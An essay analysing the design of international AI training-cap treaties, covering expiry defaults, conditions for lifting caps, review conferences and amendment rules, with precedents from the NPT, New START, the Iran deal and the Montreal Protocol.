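Withdrawal frees only the state that leaves, while an end date frees every member of a treaty at once. The length of the term matters less than what happens to the treaty's limits if governments cannot agree when the date arrives. If the limits lapse by default, the government that likes them least can remove them by refusing every offer. If they continue by default, the most cautious government can keep them in place the same way.

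### Who gains from a deadlock?

| Design | If governments cannot agree | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The limits end, and restoring them takes a new agreement | Governments that want the limits gone | New START in 2026 |
| Expiry unless the parties renew | The limits end | Governments that want the limits gone | The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) |
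| Continuation unless someone ends it | The limits stay | Governments that want to keep them, unless one party can end the treaty alone | The Washington Naval Treaty after 1936, had nobody given notice |
| A first phase that lasts until the parties agree on the next | The first phase's terms stay | Governments that those terms favour | Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964 |

Suppose two governments have capped training runs at 10²⁴ operations. When the term ends, one wants to keep the cap and the other wants to raise it to 10²⁶. If the cap expires unless they reach a new deal, the first government will probably accept 10²⁶, since the alternative is no cap at all. If the cap stays in place until they reach a new deal, the second government has to offer something in return for any increase, such as wider access for inspectors.

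The USMCA makes expiry less abrupt by scheduling a decision on extension long before the term ends. It took effect on 1 July 2020 for a term of 16 years, and Article 34.7 set the first joint review for 1 July 2026. If all three governments confirm in writing that they want to continue, the agreement is extended for another 16 years. If any of them does not, they meet every year until 2036 and can still extend it, so a refusal at the first review leaves ten years before the agreement would expire. In an AI treaty, a period that long would give cautious governments time to prepare for the end of the limits, but it would also give developers time to prepare to train once the limits ended.

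### A five-year cap with the conditions to follow

Finke proposes an agreement that caps AI training for five years. During that time the members set up a new organisation, which drafts conditions for relaxing the cap. These cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members accept the conditions, the cap rises in steps as the world meets them. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A member could also withdraw before then.

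Finke models the proposal on the ozone regime. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, governments committed mainly to research, and they agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster. The limits would apply from the first day, and governments would decide later how to lift them.

Finke wants the members to approve the conditions so that the organisation cannot impose ones that are too strict or too lax. But the members would not bargain on equal terms, because the agreement expires by default. A government that wanted to resume large training runs could reject the conditions, refuse the extension and be free of the agreement after five years. The others would accept weaker conditions the more they feared that outcome.

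The number of vetoes makes this worse. Finke assumes that the members are China and the 32 NATO states. If each of these 33 governments had an independent 98 percent chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all would accept would be only 51 percent. Real governments would coordinate, so the true figure should be higher. As a remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide for everyone. That would stop a small state from holding out for favours, but the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to the group.

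Keeping the cap in place when members fail to agree would protect the cautious governments, but would make others less willing to join. As a compromise, the cap could rise slowly instead, perhaps tripling each year, while inspections continued. A government could then still gain by refusing a deal, though much less than if the agreement lapsed. But the cap would keep rising even if the evidence about AI became more worrying.

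### What would have to be true before the cap rose?

A condition for relaxing the agreement's limits has to define "safe enough" in a way that governments can check. Member governments could, for example, ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement, and lift the limits if they no longer reduced that risk. Finke expects governments to resist handing this judgement to experts, since they may weigh the dangers differently. A government worried about unemployment would not be satisfied by an estimate of extinction risk.

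The members could instead ask the council about narrower problems. Finke sketches three such conditions, each for AI systems above a set level of ability:

- Researchers can prove mathematically that the system meets stated safety requirements.
- Paid testers cannot make the system produce harmful output within a fixed amount of time.
- Researchers can explain the system's output by listing the concepts it uses internally.

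Many developers think the first is unattainable. The second is easier to run but easy to pass too soon. In the 2025 test that Finke describes, nobody fully defeated one system's defences in about 3,000 hours of work, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the challenge to the public. The third has no agreed definition.

Other conditions for ending the cap concern events outside the laboratory. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a period without incidents while systems were limited would reveal little about stronger ones. Governments could also wait until a single international project had replaced competing companies, but any government whose participation was required could then keep the cap in force by staying out.

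Finke judges the options by four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to game it.
- **Verifiability** is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- **Precedent** is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

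The table gives the ratings and, in the last two columns, rough totals that are not in Finke's paper. A high rating counts as 3 points, a medium as 2 and a low as 1. The first total counts the criteria equally. The second follows the paper's order of importance, with weights of 4 for accuracy, 3 for sovereignty, 2 for verifiability and 1 for precedent.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Equal total | Weighted total |
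|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 8 | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 9 | 19 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 7 | 17 |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 8 | 21 |
| Global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 7 | 18 |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 8 | 23 |
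| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium | – | – |

A fixed limit scores high on verifiability because anyone can check whether the date has passed, but low on accuracy because five years will pass whether or not anyone has learned to control advanced AI. It ranks first if the criteria are weighted equally, but if accuracy counts most, it falls well behind progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope. Finke's design is meant to combine the two by making the date a deadline for writing better conditions.

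These ratings are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. The paper rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as medium in its table but low in its text. The order of the criteria also depends on the assumption that governments will come to fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared AI less, they would probably care more about sovereignty and precedent, and a plain time limit would look better.

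### The case for no end date

The MIRI draft has no end date. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees by consensus, so at first the United States and China would both have to approve any major loosening of the restrictions. The more cautious country could block the change, and the other could escape the restrictions only by withdrawing.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Leaders could shorten a longer halt later. They suggest keeping the limits until safety researchers have solved relevant problems reliably for years and agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to do the development.

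One objection to a long pause is that AI could do much of the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might not be able to solve the problem, or trustworthy enough to be given it, and that building stronger ones brings back the danger. This seems a good reason not to fix the end date in advance, but it doesn't show that the pause must last decades.

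Others do propose a date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

The value of each extra year depends on how fast safety research advances. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulated a leading country and a follower six months behind. If they raced, the chance of catastrophe was 80 percent. A shared pause of one year cut it to 27 percent, two years to 7 percent and three years to 2.3 percent, while a fourth year lowered it only to 1.5 percent. On these figures, a five-year term would be more than enough.

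But the result depends on optimistic assumptions. In the model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the leader's risk at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Scher and colleagues would not accept that safety research reduces risk so steadily. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the first country completes its development. If the follower also completes its development, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent, almost the same as in a race.

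A treaty with no end date can still become less effective over time. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, a training run at the treaty's cap after five years would match one 243 times larger at the start. Members might then need to lower the cap while the treaty is in force, but conditions for relaxing the cap only allow it to rise.

### What happened when earlier treaties reached their dates

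The best precedent for a fixed term is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although its members could not simply choose to let it expire at the first deadline. The treaty took effect in March 1970, and Article X(2) called for a conference after 25 years, where a majority of members would choose to extend it indefinitely, for one further period or for several. No single member could therefore end the treaty by blocking a decision, but the treaty had no rule for what would happen if no option won a majority.

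Most parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured extending it indefinitely, and the conference adopted the extension without a vote on 11 May 1995. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain promises, including the completion of a nuclear test ban by 1996 and support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test-ban text in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. By accepting an indefinite extension, these states had given up the next renewal vote, which would have been their best chance to press for both.

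New START took effect on 5 February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it on 3 February 2021, two weeks after President Biden took office and two days before the limits would have lapsed.

By 2026 the United States and Russia had used the only extension that New START allowed. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did too. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President Trump called instead for a new and better agreement. Russia's foreign minister said later that month that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side could check this by inspection, because inspections had stopped in March 2020.

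An earlier agreement fared better after its expiry date. The 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated in the SALT I talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. When it expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. Each could monitor the other by satellite, and both wanted the talks to succeed. An AI treaty could provide similar monitoring by keeping inspections in force after the cap expired, so that governments would at least know whether others were still keeping to it.

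The Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, would have continued past 1936 if no member had given notice. But one member's notice ended it for all five, so the default didn't preserve the limits once Japan wanted to leave. Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing; Finke's appendix incorrectly puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period. If drafters want limits to continue by default, they also need to prevent one member from ending them for everyone.

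Parts of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal were due to expire at different times. The limit on the number of working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was to last ten years. The limits on the level of enrichment and the size of the uranium stockpile were to last 15. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium ore for 25. This order was sensible because other governments could still have seen what Iran was doing after the limits ended. Opponents nevertheless made the expiry dates one of their main complaints, and President Trump cited them when he took the United States out of the deal in 2018.

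The deal also contained a clever default. If a participant reported serious non-performance to the Security Council, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing that resolution, whereas a veto can normally only block them. This mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it on 28 August, after offering Iran more time in return for talks and inspections, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia, China and Iran rejected the move as invalid.

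That date gave the Europeans a deadline they could use to press Iran, but also a reason to act before they lost the power. An AI agreement could borrow the reversed veto, for instance by making restrictions on chip exports return automatically after a reported breach. It would be better for that power to last at least as long as the limits it protects.

### Would developers stockpile and lobby?

Finke raises two objections to a fixed date. Developers confident the agreement will lapse can use the remaining time to prepare, and anyone with an interest in the renewal decision knows when to apply pressure.

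Naval history supports the concern that states will prepare for a fixed end date while an agreement is still in force. A 1930 companion to the Washington naval treaty stopped Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships until the end of 1936. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937. Japan's naval staff had asked for designs for the *Yamato* in 1934, before Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and the finished ship was far above that treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The planning and design work done while the limits applied did not break them.

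AI developers could prepare more thoroughly for the end of an agreement, because the chips that run existing models can also train new ones. A 23-day training run on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would reach a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap. If the owner doubled the cluster's computing power every year of a five-year term, a run of the same length would reach 3,200 times the cap. The owner could expand the cluster without being confident that the agreement would end, as long as customers paid to use the chips in the meantime.

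This is a strong argument for controlling hardware but a weaker one against a fixed date, because chips would also accumulate under a permanent cap, and their owners could press for withdrawal. A fixed date adds the risk that everybody will be ready to use their chips on the same day. Raising the cap in small steps would reduce that risk, as would continuing to inspect chip clusters after the first increase.

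The lobbying objection depends more directly on whether the treaty continues or lapses by default. A company that wants to train larger models has to persuade its own government to withdraw openly from a permanent treaty, but if the treaty expires, it only has to persuade one essential government not to renew. However, a firm with the best existing model might lobby to keep a cap even after the danger had passed, because it would stop competitors from overtaking it.

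### Does a pause get harder to sustain?

A permanent treaty also has a problem that grows over time. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but if the country that is behind cheats, it can reach the leader's frozen level faster in the second year of the pause than in the first.

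Monitoring has to deter countries from advancing in secret. In the model, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1 and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If detection returns both countries to the race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. The shorter the time needed to catch up, the more intensive monitoring has to be to reach that chance of detection in time.

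But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, this limits the detection rate to 0.0556 a month.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up in secret | Detection rate needed per month | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
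| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, when the follower would need 6.9 months to catch up with the leader. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and an agreement that both countries do the same safety research extends it to month 25.5. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation fails after 10.9 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, the agreement cannot start at the assumed monitoring cost.

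Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, not as a basis for setting a treaty's length. They also depend on what counts as losing. Even if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the scheduled restart, the leader reaches the end of the model's development path first, at month 39.6. The follower's secret advance is decisive only if a temporary lead is enough to win, perhaps because the follower can use that lead as a weapon.

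More generally, a cap becomes harder to defend as unused computing power builds up. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so its members would need to make monitoring much cheaper or limit the growth in chips. A known restart date helps a little near the end, because in about the last four months of the 36-month example, a cheating follower no longer has time to catch up before the leader resumes on schedule.

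### Short terms and interim agreements

Uncertainty about who will gain is a good reason to keep the first term short. Koremenos proposed in 2001 that governments choose a limited term when they do not know how an agreement will divide the gains, because they can try it, learn how it works and renegotiate. The main example was the NPT. In 1968, countries such as West Germany and Italy could not tell how much the treaty would hamper their civilian nuclear industries. When its 25-year term ended, they knew, and were content to make it permanent.

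According to the theory, a trial period is also less useful if outside events hide the agreement's effects. That could easily happen with AI. If a country's AI industry fell behind during a five-year cap, its government might struggle to tell whether the cap was responsible.

Koremenos's argument concerns the division of gains, while Scher and colleagues worry about whether superintelligence can be made safe. Five years may be long enough to learn who benefits from a cap but too short to answer the safety question. Drafters could therefore set fixed terms for the provisions on money, votes and access to chips, and keep the cap in force while governments renegotiate those provisions.

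Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. The United States and its allies took only two years to reach them, signing in 1964. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, though important decisions also needed some allied support. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform as well as the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work.

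The interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the satellites kept working and the United States gained from every delay. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent and took the management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The United States accepted this although a deadlock would have favoured it, so a country that benefits from the default terms may still agree to change them when it needs its partners.

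Two related proposals apply the same idea. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first AGI project could turn into a world government and should therefore start under a time-limited interim arrangement.

All three proposals are about building AGI together, and a cap on training would need different terms. The proposals also depend on the weaker members still having some power when the terms are renegotiated. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise of later talks valuable to Europe. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a deal if its lead in AI is growing. Its allies should also be wary, because a country that already controlled AGI might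 have little reason to honour a promise to renegotiate.

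## What can review conferences change?

Governments can change a treaty while it is in force. Both AI drafts provide for regular review conferences, but a treaty may allow such a conference to discuss a problem but not act on it.

The powers to *discuss*, *adjust* and *amend* a treaty are often confused. Governments that discuss a treaty can compare evidence and make non-binding recommendations. Adjusting a treaty means changing a number or technical definition within it, for example by lowering a compute cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. Amending it means rewriting the articles themselves, such as those on what the treaty prohibits and who votes.

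| Text | Discuss | Adjust limits | Amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | All parties, at least once a year | A future agency; no rule until it exists | No rule |
| MIRI draft, paper | All parties, every three years | The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), unless the United States or China vetoes the change | The United States and China, by consensus |
| MIRI draft, book website | All parties, at least once a year, plus a review every three years | A majority of a 15-member council | Every party must accept, or none reject within 90 days |
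| NPT | All parties, every five years | No numerical limits to adjust | Special majority; binds only states that ratify |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All parties, about every five years | No numerical limits to adjust | Majority of the parties; binds only states that accept |
| Montreal Protocol | All parties, every year | Two-thirds vote as a last resort; binds every party | Two-thirds vote as a last resort, then ratification; binds only states that ratify |

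### Who can change the AI drafts?

The 2023 compute-cap draft has the most frequent reviews. Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva a year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the threshold above which AI development is banned. Article X requires a yearly conference to discuss the treaty as a whole and the lower threshold for regulation. Miotti expected both thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms and even new prompting techniques would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computation.

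But the draft has no voting rule and no article on amendments. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If the same rule applied to the thresholds, a state that rejected a cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations could keep training up to the old limit, and the others would have little reason to accept the lower one.

Article VI would have an international agency adjust the thresholds, but the parties only promise to negotiate in good faith to create one. The NPT contains a similar promise about nuclear disarmament, and 56 years after it took effect the nuclear powers still have their weapons. The agency would also research powerful AI, and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Someone else should make that final decision, because the agency would be judging its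 own work.

In the paper by Scher and colleagues, Article XIV(5) requires the Executive Council to convene a review conference every three years after the agreement takes effect. All parties can attend, but the article gives them no vote. Since amendments need only the Executive Council's consensus, the United States and China could at first together rewrite any article, including the one on withdrawal. They would have to circulate and explain their proposal, but the other parties could not block it. Those parties could recommend amendments of their own, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

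Technical changes do not have to wait for the conference. The CTB tests models trained within the limits and uses the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. If waiting would pose a security risk, its Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft does not settle whether the Director-General could issue the same change again. If so, one official could keep a rule in force against the wishes of the United States or China, since removing the Director-General also requires both countries to agree.

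*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, spreads these powers more widely. Each party has one vote at a yearly conference, which sets overall policy and elects members of the 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of those seats but have no veto. If the council cannot reach consensus on a new training threshold within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change the threshold even if the United States and China both objected.

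Amendments are much harder to pass in the website's version. A third of the parties must support considering one, and every party must then accept it. A quicker route lets a change recommended by the council pass unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same 90-day rule, but only for technical changes. The rule helps when a government is slow to reply, though a single objector could still block the amendment.

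The boundary between an adjustment and an amendment is therefore important. A council majority could try to raise the cap a thousandfold by calling the increase a change of definition. Opponents would answer that such a large increase defeats the purpose of the article on training and so needs an amendment. The treaty could prevent this dispute by stating how far the council may move each threshold.

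### How a consensus rule can loosen a cap

Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule protects the number written in the treaty, but as Finke points out, better data and algorithms can make a compute cap less restrictive without anybody changing that number.

If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the parties would have to cut a cap of 10²⁴ operations to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three to hold capabilities steady. Under the paper's rule, either the United States or China could block every cut. A deadlock would favour whichever country was less worried about AI, even though the agreement has no end date. The ban on certain AI research should slow these efficiency gains, but Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may be impossible to stop.

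Different rules for lowering and raising the cap would work better. The cap could fall automatically as the CTB measured improvements in efficiency, unless the Executive Council agreed to stop the cut. Any increase would still need consensus. Neither government could then weaken the cap simply by refusing to agree, but the CTB's measurements would become a target for lobbying, so both governments would want to check them.

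### NPT reviews since 1975

The NPT is the main model for these conferences, and the MIRI draft copies its description of what a review is for. The NPT's parties have held 11 reviews since 1975 but agreed on a final document reviewing the treaty at only four, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 1995 they made the treaty permanent but could not agree on a review of how it had worked.

Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) describes the final document as requiring unanimous approval. The conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. In practice, a single government can therefore block a final document if it is willing to take the blame.

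The 2015 conference ended in a clash over the Middle East, and the 2022 conference in a clash over Ukraine. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the latest conference, Elbahtimy (2026) argues that these clashes hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. On that view, the conferences would not have produced a good document even if those disputes had been settled.

The 2026 conference lasted four weeks and ended on 22 May, again without agreement. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, went through four versions of the text. By the fourth, he had dropped all mention of North Korea and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. A single paragraph on Iran remained in brackets, which mark disputed wording. It included the statement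 that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

Viet did not put the text forward for adoption. The United States accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) instead attributed the failure to references to Iran's programme that the United States had apparently insisted on. The American delegate then tried to have the paragraphs on strengthening the review process adopted separately, but that failed after Russia and China objected.

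The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. A failed review is therefore much less dangerous than a failed renewal vote, but it can still damage confidence in a treaty. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The next conference is not until 2031.

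Even a successful review may have little effect. At the NPT review conference in May 2000, the parties, including the United States, agreed that it was important to preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nineteen months later, the United States gave notice that it was leaving that treaty. The conference agreement made this decision more awkward to defend but did not forbid it.

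A consensus rule would be particularly unhelpful at an AI review conference if inspectors suspected a member of secretly training a forbidden model, because that member could block any document that mentioned the evidence. It would be simpler to publish the inspectors' findings whether or not the conference agreed on them. A majority could then adopt conclusions, and other governments could attach their objections.

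### Voluntary reports on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its parties have used review conferences to partly make up for this. Scher and colleagues note that these conferences have strengthened the treaty through non-binding "confidence-building measures", since formal amendments are rare. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they expanded the list.

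Fewer than half of the parties have sent in a report in most years since then. The measures also depend on governments being honest. The Soviet Union joined the 1986 decision while running a large secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Finke adds that the United States still accuses Russia of violating the convention and that Russia accuses it of the same.

Governments could probably agree on a similar exchange of information about AI chip clusters more quickly than on inspections. It would help governments that wanted to reassure each other, and satellite images might expose some false reports about large sites. But it would do little to stop a government that was determined to cheat, which could leave a secret cluster off its list.

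### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a much better model for revising a compute cap. Its parties can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting where they decide on it. They try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change.

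The change binds all the parties, including any that voted against it. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that such a change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice of the decision.

The states in the two-thirds majority originally also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this consumption requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries covered by special terms and of the other parties, so neither group can now force a change on the other.

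An AI treaty could require changes to be approved by states with a set share of computing power, or by separate majorities of states with many AI chips and states with few. The first rule might let the United States block a change alone, which could make the treaty easier for it to accept. The second would give states with few chips real influence, but the United States and China might refuse to be outvoted by countries with much less at stake.

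The Montreal Protocol's parties used adjustments to make the treaty far stricter. In 1987 they had agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990 they decided to phase out these CFCs by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments bound every party.

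Some changes only replaced one number with another. In 1995, the parties lowered a figure in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Parties to an AI agreement could lower a compute cap in the same way.

By most accounts, the parties have adopted all these adjustments by consensus. The voting rule still probably helped, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise beforehand. At an NPT review, by contrast, a government that refuses every compromise can expect to block agreement.

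However, the parties cannot add a new chemical by adjustment. They need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting of June 1990 adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), while the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992.

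The same division would apply to an AI agreement. The parties could quickly lower a cap on training, but might need an amendment to restrict a new kind of AI that required few specialised chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would probably need updating if such AI appeared, and that enforcement could become much harder.

Governments may also be less willing to use these powers for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives, and financial and technical help for developing countries. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but an AI developer's most obvious substitute for more computation is a better algorithm, which would defeat the purpose of the cap.

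AI also develops much faster than ozone depletion, which Finke describes as slow and roughly linear. The Montreal procedure takes about a year from proposal to legal effect, even without delays. An AI treaty could use the same binding vote but would need much shorter deadlines.

### Is three years too long between reviews?

One test of the MIRI draft's interval is how much AI could improve between conferences. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), based on an 80 percent success rate.

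If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If systems could complete one-hour tasks at one review, then by the next review three years later they could complete 512-hour tasks, about three months of full-time work for a person. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the increase would be about 380-fold.

A treaty in force should slow this trend considerably, because the trend comes from a period with no cap on training and no ban on research. The table therefore includes a slower case, with an invented doubling time of eight months. The last column shows the gain from better methods alone, which would be threefold each year.

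| Time between reviews | Task length, doubling every 4 months | Task length, doubling every 8 months | Gain from better methods under a fixed compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times | 3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 23 times | 27 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | 181 times | 243 times |

The five-year row extrapolates far beyond the tasks in today's tests, so its first figure is mainly a reason not to copy the NPT's interval. But even on the slower estimates, three years looks too long to wait between reviews of the thresholds. Scher and colleagues write that the interval "may need to be further shortened". A yearly conference, as in the 2023 draft, would leave much less progress to catch up on, provided that it could change the cap.

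Some researchers want compute thresholds revised far more often than that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the paper behind the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, cites Heim and Koessler's argument for revising them as often as every couple of months. Diplomats could hardly hold full conferences at that pace, so a permanent technical body would have to make the revisions. Scholefield and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act already leaves revisions of its compute threshold to such a body, the EU AI Office.

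If the CTB can adjust the thresholds promptly, a three-year interval for the full conference is easier to defend. The conference could concentrate on questions that a technical body should not settle alone, such as whether the limits are worth their economic cost. However, in the paper's version the conference is also the only scheduled meeting to which all parties must be invited, which is a good reason to hold it every year even if the thresholds do not depend on it.

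Finke suggests that governments might eventually avoid constant revision by limiting what AI systems can do, for instance by banning any system able to copy itself without human help or carry out cyberattacks at a set level of skill. Better algorithms would not weaken such a ban the way they weaken a compute cap. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but note that nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it. An inspector can estimate a training run's computation in advance, which is why both AI drafts rely on a compute cap that the parties will have to keep lowering.

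## Do these clauses protect states from an agency that abuses its power?

A state's right to leave restrains an international agency only if the other members would lose something they need when it left. The United States has used threats to leave to restrain agencies. A country with one or two data centres would have no such leverage, and under the MIRI draft it would also have very little say over the agency while it remained a member.

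### What abuse might look like

Suppose the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency in the MIRI draft, cut the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. Members may keep running the models they already have, and American and Chinese companies own most of the strongest ones, so those companies would lose little. A country that hoped to train its own model would lose its chance. The CTB could defend the cut on safety grounds, because better methods do make smaller training runs more dangerous, and it would be hard to tell an honest cut from a self-serving one. The CTB may also allow exceptions above the limit, for example for medical technology, but the United States and China can each veto them, so either could hold back another country's companies.

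Inspections could also become a way to collect secrets. Before a training run above 10²² operations, a member must show the CTB all of its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be in the building, and both must approve the run in writing. The CTB then passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to those two governments. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, but they can remember how a rival's training method works. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks as one of the plan's drawbacks.

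The UN weapons inspections in Iraq are a precedent for this kind of misuse. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Many of the inspectors were on loan from governments. When the Security Council replaced the inspectorate that December, it required the new staff to be UN employees.

An agency might also keep its powers after the danger had passed. Its staff's jobs would depend on the halt, and a government that was behind in AI when the halt began might welcome continued limits on its rival. Under the paper's amendment rule, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place for everyone.

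Governments already argue about international control of AI. On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He supported international dialogue but not a "global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). At the same meeting, the heads of leading AI companies asked the UN to set controls on the technology (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

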